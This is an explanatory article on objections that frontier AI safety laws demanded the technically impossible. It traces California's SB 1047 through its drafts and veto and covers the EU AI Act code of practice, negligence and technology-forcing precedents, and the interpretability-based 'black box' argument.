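# Technical-infeasibility objections to frontier AI safety legislation

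## The bills, the European code and their critics

Technical-infeasibility objections to frontier AI safety legislation are arguments that developers cannot do what a proposed law would require. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a developer is the company or group that trains the model and decides whether to release it. Lawmakers have proposed that developers test these models for dangerous abilities, give some assurance that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe, and keep a degree of control over it after release. Critics have replied that the tests do not exist, that nobody can honestly give the assurance, or that developers lose control of a model once it is public. Some have added that nobody understands how the models work well enough to attempt any of this.

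Two pieces of lawmaking drew most of these objections. California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) from February to August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and then drafted an accompanying code of practice, which it finished in July 2025. The bill and the code both changed while people argued about them. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, and a criticism that applied to one version may not apply to the next.

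### From training to release

A model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. The developer feeds it text, code and images and has it predict, piece by piece, what comes next. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. After trillions of predictions, the model can write, program and answer questions. Engineers do not program these abilities directly, so developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it.

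Training on this scale takes months on many thousands of chips. A developer can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations it will require, so lawmakers in California and Brussels used that number to decide which models a law should cover.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on new data. It changes the model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding the answers that graders prefer, and teaching it to refuse certain requests. A trained refusal is one kind of safeguard, a measure that keeps a capability from being misused. Other safeguards include filters on the model's inputs and outputs and limits on who may use it.

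Testing goes on during and after all of this. A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through a step in making a weapon or break into a practice computer network. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it refused. Careful testers therefore try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They may give the model software tools or fine-tune it for the task. In separate tests of the safeguards, people try to get past the refusals and filters as a determined user would.

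The developer then chooses how to release the model, and much of the later argument depends on this choice. If it offers the model as a service, through an app or an API for other companies' software, the weights stay on computers it controls. It can log requests, suspend accounts, add a filter when someone finds a vulnerability, or withdraw the model. If it instead publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can copy the model, run it privately and fine-tune it, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

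### SB 1047 from February to August 2024

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as models trained on that scale in 2024. It was aimed at hazardous capabilities. A model had one if it could be used to cause a "critical harm" that would be significantly harder to cause without it. Critical harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other harms of comparable severity.

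Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a *positive safety determination*, a finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A developer that made the finding certified it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. For a weaker model, the developer could base the finding on the model scoring lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or one that already had a determination. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, interpreted this to mean that only organisations training the most powerful models would have had to argue their case from scratch.

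A developer that could not make the finding required for the exemption could still train its model, though critics often overlooked this. It had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to state in advance which tests and results would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. It also had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with such a capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. That standard was in the bill from the start, alongside the exemption test, which sounded more demanding. The bill did forbid training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

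After training, the developer had to test the model's capabilities and see whether it could now make the determination. If not, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing the model, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Afterwards, the developer had to submit an annual certification to the state and report any safety incident to it within 72 hours.

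The March 20 version kept this structure but added relief for honest mistakes, according to the analysis in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A developer that wrongly made the determination in good faith still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other duties. Wiener's April 16 amendments, printed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and provided that a developer "may", rather than "shall", decide whether its model qualified. The underlying test stayed the same and was still in the May 16 version, which the Senate passed five days later. The summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) quotes the words "reasonably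 exclude the possibility".

Amendments on June 5 removed those words, after the bill had reached the Assembly, the legislature's other house. The amended bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer claiming the exemption to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. A new definition specified that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The amendments also limited the bill to models whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and removed the clause on models of similar performance. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, some supporters of regulation disliked the narrower scope because it confined the law to the largest and best-financed models. Lacourt wrote for the European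 Audiovisual Observatory that no model had yet cost that much to train.

Amendments removed the exemption two weeks later. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, describes them as "eliminating the limited duty exemption" and putting a simpler scheme in its place. Every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol before training, assess the model's risks before using or releasing it, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The committee's list of duties before training no longer includes a ban on starting to train, and neither does the final bill.

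The July 3 version, which was under consideration when the loudest objections arrived, kept this scheme. Foley & Lardner's (2024) summary for clients says that before training a model, a developer had to have cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down and a protocol giving reasonable assurance. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), a model was covered at that time only if it met both the computing and cost thresholds.

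The last large changes came out of committee on August 15 and entered the text on August 19. They replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard, which means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed this change to the fact that models can behave unexpectedly and developers could not foresee every harm. A second amendment required developers to record specific tests before release instead of specifying them before training. Calvin explained that testing is iterative and "it might not be possible to specify tests upfront". In both explanations, he concedes something to the bill's critics.

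The concession on tests was limited. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still required a developer to identify a testing procedure before training and to describe how it would assess the risks of later modifications. It postponed until release only the requirement to record specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and limited the main civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that some of the changes came from the AI developer Anthropic. More amendments followed on August 22, and the legislature voted on the resulting text.

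| Version (2024) | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Decide whether a positive safety determination is possible; otherwise security, shutdown capability and a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" | Capability tests; reasonable safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Annual certification; incident reports within 72 hours |
| March 20 | As in February, with relief for good-faith errors | As in February | As in February |
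| May 16 | Determination now an optional "limited duty exemption"; test still "reasonably exclude the possibility" | As in February | As in February |
| July 3 | No exemption; protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | Risk assessment; reasonable safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Annual certification; incident reports within 72 hours |
| August 22 | Protocol built on a duty of "reasonable care"; testing procedure in outline | Risk assessment with repeatable test records; reasonable care over safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Annual statement to the Attorney General; yearly outside audit from 2026; incident reports within 72 hours |

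### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed its version on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. The August figures are the official counts as reproduced by FastDemocracy; Wiener's same-day press releases gave 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Opposition in the Senate grew over the summer, although the bill's duties had on the whole become lighter.

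Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that a law triggered by cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

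Newsom did not claim in the message that developers were unable to carry out the tests, write the protocols or exercise the care that the bill demanded. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He came closest to the infeasibility argument when he complained that the evidence was immature. He called AI a technology "still in its infancy", noted that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were changing quickly, and insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was still developing its guidance on national security risks. But he asked whether regulators should look at a system's "actual risks" regardless of its size, which suggests he thought those risks could be assessed.

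Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". In 2025, California enacted SB 53 and New York enacted the RAISE Act, both narrower laws on frontier models.

### The European code of practice

The European Union passed its statute first and worked out the technical detail afterwards. The AI Act, in force since August 1, 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that bring systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify how, so a voluntary code of practice shows providers how they can meet these duties.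 The European Commission's AI Office began the drafting on September 30, 2024, the day after Newsom's veto. Independent experts chaired the process, and hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups commented. The chairs published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024 and on March 11, 2025, and the Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission's power to enforce them.

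### Who objected and who defended

Business associations opposed SB 1047 from the spring. The largest coalition formed around the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), whose member companies stood to bear the compliance costs and liability. In an August alert to members, CalChamber called the bill's requirements "vague, overbroad and impractical, and at times infeasible". Parts of the alert were out of date. It said the bill required a positive safety determination before training, but even the February text had only required developers to decide whether they could make one, and amendments had removed the term in April and the underlying exemption in June. CalChamber also quoted a duty on data centres to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, where the June committee version had "train". Its mention of criminal penalties was fair when it appeared, because the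 perjury provision stayed in the bill until mid-August.

Several other objectors had a direct interest in open-weight models. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, and a later one could well have crossed the bill's threshold. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta had launched in December 2023, brought together companies and universities that promote open development of AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had invested in start-ups that build or depend on open-weight models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, taught AI to a large online audience and ran a fund that builds AI companies. Jeremy Howard had helped to establish fine-tuning of language models as a method, and his teaching and his company relied on being able to modify other people's models.

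Researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a statement that the bill would discourage the open releases their work depended on. They also criticized "the unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". This objection was more fundamental because the whole bill relied on such assessments. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued in *Fortune* on August 6 that no developer can predict every possible use of a model.

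Representative Zoe Lofgren had a stake in the bill because her San Jose district was full of technology firms and she was the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for science and technology. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, she wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill would hold companies to guidance that did not yet exist.

On the same day, four professors sent California's leaders a letter supporting the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks; Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. The three scientists had warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so their main stake was their reputations. Bengio later chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code. In *Letter to CA state leadership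 from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it relied on companies' own assessments of risk. Their letter, like Lofgren's letter and Li's article, addressed the July text, which contained the stricter "reasonable assurance" standard that the bill dropped within two weeks.

Wiener, who introduced SB 1047, had a stake in its passage. His standard reply to claims that its demands were impractical was that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", as his office put it in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had made a similar argument in June, describing the risk assessments as broadly in line with procedures that developers "already claim to implement".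 This argument is strong against the claim that developers cannot test at all, since several of them were promising to do so. It is weaker against the claim that the tests cannot support the level of assurance a law demands, because a company can run every test it has promised and still not know how much assurance a clean result provides.

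## What "infeasible" means and how much certainty the laws demanded

Critics who called SB 1047 infeasible, impossible, impractical or unworkable meant at least five different things. Some thought the bill contradicted itself. Others thought it asked for something no method could ever deliver, or that no method could deliver yet. Some accepted that developers could comply but thought the cost too high. Others complained that the wording was too vague for anyone to know when they had complied. Different evidence bears on each complaint, and a legislature would answer each with a different amendment.

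### Five complaints

A coalition led by CalChamber argued that the bill contradicted itself. It said a developer had to train a model before testing it but could not train it until it had found it safe, so the bill "places developers in a perpetual catch-22". Staff quoted and rejected this argument in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The March version of the bill let a developer train without a positive safety determination, and staff expected most developers to do so. Reading the bill is enough to settle a dispute of this kind, without evidence about AI, and the text supported the committee.

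The coalition repeated the argument in June, although the California Legislature had made the exemption optional in April. This time it persuaded staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose *SB 1047* (2024) said the exemption put developers "in an impossible position" and recommended deleting it. The coalition was right, more narrowly, that few frontier developers could have claimed the exemption before training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist.

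The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made the more sweeping claim that developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused for various harmful purposes", and argued that this was unreasonable for a general-purpose technology. If a law really required this, more research would not make compliance possible, because a model that is good at legitimate chemistry or programming will also be of some use to criminals. The legislature would have to lower the standard.

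Claims about present methods are more modest. Ng (2024) objected in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that developers would have to certify the nature and magnitude of the critical harms a model might cause when "even leading AI researchers aren't sure what harms models might cause or enable". Because such a claim can stop being true within two years, it is a better argument for postponing a duty or funding research than for having no duty.

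Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to "technically and operationally complex obligations that are expensive and burdensome to comply with", above all for start-ups. This objection depends on which companies would bear the cost, and the firm overstated how many would. It wrote that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training. It cited several that had raised more than that from investors, but the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model. The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would fall under the law, but the July text placed the main duties on developers, meaning those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm did identify a real gap in the fine-tuning threshold, which had no dollar figure until the August amendments added one of $10 million.

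Ng also made the complaint about vagueness, writing that "developers can't be sure how to avoid breaking the law". A developer might meet a vague duty easily without knowing it.

Judging any of these claims requires knowing which text the critic was describing, in what sense the critic thought it infeasible, and what evidence existed then and exists now. For example, the R Street Institute letter is undated, but it describes both the limited duty exemption and the $100 million threshold, and only the June 5 version contained both. The letter calls the standard a guarantee, although legislators had just defined it as less than certainty.

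### The argument from certainty

Most claims that the bill demanded the impossible rest on a short argument:

- The law demands assurance against critical harm.
- Assurance means a guarantee.
- Nobody can give such a guarantee.
- Therefore nobody can comply.

Nobody can give such a guarantee, because a developer can try only a finite number of prompts, and users will later combine the model with tools and data that the testers never saw. The bill's drafters appear to have accepted this, since the February, June and August texts all required developers to assess, in their annual filings, the risk that following their own safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent harm.

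What developers had to give assurance of changed between drafts, as did the level of confidence required. In February, a developer seeking the exemption had to vouch that its model lacked a hazardous capability. From late June, the developer's protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an *unreasonable risk* of critical harm. That is much easier to vouch for. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon has a hazardous capability even if it never leaves the developer's computers, but the risk it poses also depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it.

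Let *p* be the probability that a model causes or enables a critical harm. A guarantee means that *p* = 0. The July standard can be written as P(*p* < *t*) ≥ *c*, which means the developer must have confidence of at least *c* that *p* is below some tolerable level *t*. The bill barred only unreasonable risk, so *t* was greater than zero, and its definition of reasonable assurance excluded certainty, so *c* was less than one. The legislature did not specify a value for *t* or *c*.

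The claim that assurance means a guarantee was most plausible for the early drafts, whose phrase "exclude the possibility" ordinarily means showing that something cannot be so. The test was also stricter because a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

But the California Legislature's February text put some limits on the word "reasonably". A determination was unreasonable if the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release, or if the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division or a body that either of them cited had identified it. The clause was not exhaustive, so a court might have found other risks foreseeable, but a developer that had tested for everything its peers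 and the official bodies knew about would have had a good defence. The same text directed the state, when drafting model jury instructions, to consider how accurately a developer had measured risks "insofar as reasonably possible given the state of the art".

The June draft dropped both the exemption and the passage on foreseeable risks. That left "reasonable assurance", which the draft defined for the first time. The definition did not require even "practical certainty", presumably meaning confidence so high that people act as if no doubt remained, so nobody could fairly read the phrase as a guarantee any longer. But it did not specify how far below certainty a developer could stop.

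Modified models were a hard case under every draft of the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection favoured the bill but, like its opponents, talked about guarantees. They wrote that the original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of models that other people had fine-tuned below the threshold, and doubted that this was possible.

The August change to "reasonable care" shifted attention from the model to the developer's conduct. The California Legislature's final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken such care:

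- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

These were "relevant but not conclusive". The text also allowed for practical limits. Developers had to record their tests "as and when reasonably possible" and take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable "to the extent reasonably possible".

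One clause still barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, however careful they had been. A court would probably have judged the risk by what people could have known at the time, but the clause did not require this.

| Standard | Where it applied | What the developer had to show | Room for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | In no draft | No critical harm can occur | None |
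| "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | Exemption, February to May | No hazardous capability or anything close to one, even after modification | Probably, for risks that no peer or official body had identified; from March, for good-faith errors reported in time |
| "Reasonable assurance" | Protocol, February to mid-August; exemption in early June | In July: the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Some, from June, but of unknown size |
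| "Reasonable care" | Final text, August | The developer acted as a reasonable person would have | Harm alone does not prove a violation |

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent phrase and left the drafters of the code of practice to work out how much mitigation was enough.

### The August letters

Two groups of opponents kept talking about guarantees after the standard had changed to reasonable care. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, written after the mid-August amendments, a business coalition compared the bill to a law that required engine makers to "guarantee that no one can use or misuse the engine" to build a dangerous vehicle, and made them "automatically liable" if someone did. The final text required developers to take reasonable care, and its definition of critical harm excluded harms that their models had not caused or materially enabled, so neither part of the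 comparison fits.

NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, and seven other groups told Newsom that developers would have "to provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm". The grammar suggests that they put the new term into an old sentence, since people provide assurance but take care. They also quoted eight members of Congress, who had written that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". The members' letter is dated August 15, the day the amendments came out of committee, so they were responding to the older, stricter text.

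The critics who complained of vagueness had a better case. In its letter of August 2, Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill's definition of reasonable assurance said only that the term did not mean certainty. Beyond that, the firm wrote, "there is no guidance provided as to the meaning" of the term. It cited Supreme Court decisions that require laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. The firm accepted that courts could clarify the bill over time, but thought the uncertainty would deter developers in the meantime, when their work mattered most.

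Six days later, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support open-source software and AI, called the definition "open-ended" and asked the legislature to work out a better one with developers and academics. They also argued that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. This argument was weaker, since the bill covered only critical harms that the model had helped to cause. But their request for a better definition was reasonable. The Senate Judiciary Committee had conceded in the spring that the bill's language was "arguably overly vague", partly because so many of its definitions relied on the word "reasonable". Later in April, legislators narrowed the list of outside guidance that developers had to follow, dropping practices "generally recognized by relevant experts" in universities and non-profits.

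A court probably would not have struck the bill down for vagueness on this ground alone. American law often requires people to behave reasonably. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the criminal provisions of the main federal antitrust law, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that in many areas of law "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. But courts expect more precision when a law carries criminal penalties, so Andreessen Horowitz's complaint was strongest while the bill exposed company officers to prosecution for perjury. The complaint weakened somewhat when legislators removed that provision two weeks later.

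The California Chamber of Commerce coalition also asked whether, given the stakes, it is "ever reasonable to move forward with a model" if the developer cannot eliminate the possibility that someone will use it to cause a critical harm. The question is a good one, because if the answer is no, the new standard of reasonable care in effect requires developers to guarantee that no one will use their models to cause such harm.

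### How negligence law treats unsettled practice

Negligence law gives a fairly clear answer in principle. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would eliminate a risk. If the risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance of $500 million in damage, the expected loss is $50,000 and the developer may leave the precaution out. If the risk is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, the developer has to take the precaution. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure U.S. agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, those deaths would be a $100 billion loss, which makes the expected loss $10 million.

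It can therefore be reasonable to proceed with some risk remaining. But the formula needs a probability. If credible estimates of that second risk run from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected loss ranges from $100,000 to $100 million, and two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions. Much of the vagueness that critics complained of comes from not knowing this probability, which better drafting would not supply.

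Courts can also judge reasonable care in an industry with no settled practice, because what other companies do is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't decide the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings, and few tug companies supplied one. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault, writing that for some precautions "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". But radios already existed and were cheap, and Hand's rule does not require anyone to use a device that has not been invented.

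Under SB 1047, a developer could not have been careless for failing to run a test that did not exist, but skipping a useful test could have been careless even if its competitors skipped it too, so the comparison with other developers was relevant but not conclusive. If no test could show whether a model was dangerous, a court could still have asked whether releasing it without knowing was reasonable, or whether the developer should have limited access first.

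Ng worried that a jury would decide years later, when views on AI had changed, that a developer's safeguards had not been reasonable. Jurors are supposed to judge conduct by what people could have known at the time, but they find it hard to ignore what happened next. A developer could have cited the final bill's four considerations in its defence, but the bill had no safe harbour, meaning a list of steps that would have protected the developer from liability if it followed them.

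The bill's defenders replied that developers already faced this uncertainty. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that ordinary tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care, and argues that the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law". The bill did help by listing relevant considerations. But the summary defines an unreasonable risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which shows how little guidance the term gives by itself.

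Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing liability was narrower than this, because software companies usually have contracts with their users, and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses between contracting parties. That limit matters less for critical harms, where most victims would have no contract with the company and would have suffered injury or property damage. The larger change allowed the Attorney General to seek penalties before anyone was hurt, if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety.

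### Rules that demand more than industry can do

A rule that nobody can comply with today may still be a good rule. Legislators sometimes set a requirement that industry cannot yet meet and expect companies to develop the technology to meet it. Such rules are called technology-forcing, and the best-known examples concern cars.

In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent a year later. No production car came close to meeting these standards. But Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend them for a year if a company showed that it had tried in good faith to comply, that the technology was not available, and that a delay was in the public interest. The EPA also had to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences.

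Several carmakers applied in 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, turned them down. The academy had reported that the technology was not yet available, and no test car had driven the required 50,000 miles and still met the limits. Ruckelshaus relied instead on a prediction, which his staff made by adjusting test-car results for expected improvements in fuel and for wear on the equipment.

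In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA administrator but left the standards in place. The judges held that the companies had to prove that the technology was unavailable, but that once they had presented serious evidence, the EPA had to show that its prediction was reliable. The judges also compared the consequences of a wrong decision. An unnecessary delay would mean another year of somewhat dirtier new cars, while refusing a necessary one could halt production at a major company, or force the EPA to back down at the last minute and so penalise whichever company had invested most in complying.

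Ruckelshaus then granted the delay and set interim limits strict enough that carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models. Congress postponed the full standards several more times. New cars met the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits in the early 1980s and the nitrogen oxide limit in the 1990s, years after the deadline.

California's experience with electric cars was less encouraging. In 1990, the state's Air Resources Board required that 2 percent of the new cars the largest carmakers offered there in 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 10 percent in 2003. In practice, this meant battery-powered cars. By the end of 1995, an expert panel working for the board had concluded that suitable batteries would not be ready for mass production in time. The board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002, and later let carmakers meet much of the 2003 quota with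 hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Electric cars eventually reached the mass market, using a type of battery first used in portable electronics. By 2023, 25 years after the first deadline, plug-in cars made up about a quarter of new sales in California.

SB 1047 was mostly not a technology-forcing law, because reasonable care requires only precautions that exist. The early exemption set a demanding test, but it only offered lighter duties to developers that could rule out a hazardous capability. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk came closest to forcing new technology, because a developer with such a model would have had to find a better safeguard or hold the model back.

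For some safety measures, AI companies were in much the same position as carmakers in the early 1970s. They were few and well funded, and they already had working versions of capability tests, security for model weights and monitoring of the models they hosted. A legal duty could push them to spend more on improving these. But the 1970 standards had numerical limits and an agreed laboratory test for measuring compliance, and frontier AI had neither in 2024. Congress had also given carmakers a formal procedure for proving infeasibility, with test data and an independent scientific review. SB 1047's opponents made their claims in letters and did not have to produce evidence.

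Other problems look more like the electric car battery. Nobody can say when researchers will find a safeguard that someone with a model's weights can't remove by fine-tuning, or a way to explain everything that happens inside a large model. More money may help, but a law with a fixed deadline for either would risk setting one that developers can't meet.

The judges' comparison of errors in 1973 also applies to AI, though people disagree about the result. NetChoice and its fellow signatories called the harms that SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". If they were right, it made sense to wait for better methods, much as the court was willing to accept another year of dirtier cars. But if a model could plausibly help someone kill thousands of people, releasing it by mistake would be far worse than delaying it by mistake, and the lack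 of reliable tests would be a reason for more caution. The case for caution is even stronger for open-weight models, because the developer cannot take them back.

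## Whether a model must be understood before it can be tested

Some objections to testing start from how little anyone understands about the models themselves. In full, the argument is:

- Nobody can explain why a frontier model produces the outputs it does.
- Without such an explanation, nobody can trust the result of a test.
- The proposed laws required developers to test their models and act on the results.
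- Therefore developers could not do what the laws required.

This is the black-box argument, named after the engineering term for a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. If the argument is sound, lowering SB 1047's standard from reasonable assurance to reasonable care could not have fixed the bill, because developers' test results would carry no information under either standard.

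### Who made the argument

Few people made the full argument in the fight over SB 1047. Its opening claim, that nobody understands how the models work, was common but often came from people who build them. Anthropic's interpretability team introduces its research on the site *Transformer Circuits Thread* with the remark about AI models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Opponents who called the bill impossible mostly gave reasons other than the black-box argument. Chamber of Progress (2024), a trade group for technology companies, came closest to it in April, when it objected that developers would have to make a positive safety determination "before the capabilities of a model are even truly knowable". But it was objecting to judging a model before training it, which implies that the capabilities become knowable later. The March coalition letter from CalChamber (2024) conflicts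 more clearly with the black-box argument. Its catch-22 argument, that a developer "needs to test the model by training it in a controlled environment", assumes that such a test would be informative. If the black-box argument were right, it would make no difference whether testing came before or after training.

Other critics objected that developers can't control how people use their models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face made this point with their word-processor comparison, and the members of Congress whom NetChoice quoted wrote that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do". A complete theory of the model's internals would not answer this objection, since programmers understand word processors and still can't predict what people will type into them. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* called the requirements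 "technically infeasible", and in the same sentence warned of chilled innovation and reduced access to the newest models.

The milder claim, that the science was young, was much more common, and Lofgren and Ng both made it. The California researchers who called capability assessment "unscientific" came closer to saying that tests prove nothing, though an immature method can still produce some evidence.

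### What the laws asked developers to explain

No version of SB 1047 required a developer to explain a model's internal workings. The early drafts defined a hazardous capability by what people could get the model to do. They told developers to follow guidance that, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, included testing procedures that developers of comparable models already used. The final bill required that a model's actions be traceable to that model, but it did not require developers to explain why the model took them.

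The AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with methods that reflect the state of the art. Examples in the final code of practice include question sets, simulations and attacks by testers, all of which examine the model's behaviour. An annex to the Act also requires providers to document their design choices and, where applicable, the relevance of the model's "different parameters". That phrase appears in a passage about how the provider designed and trained the model, so reading it as a duty to account for billions of weights would be a stretch.

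SB 1047's general standard could still have led to a duty to inspect a model's internals. If a cheap and reliable internal monitor had come into use, a court applying the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* might have found a developer careless for omitting it.

### Looking inside a model

Models are opaque even though their developers can read every number in them. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The developer can record all the activations but cannot easily tell what they stand for. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these internal workings.

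The obvious place to begin is the neuron, which produces a single number in the list. Many neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

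Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts again. It rewrites a list of activations *h* as a weighted sum of entries from a large dictionary:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training pushes almost all the weights *a* to zero, so only a few entries describe any one moment. Each entry *d* is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, then check the label by adding the feature to the model's activations. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, adding it should make the model write about the bridge.

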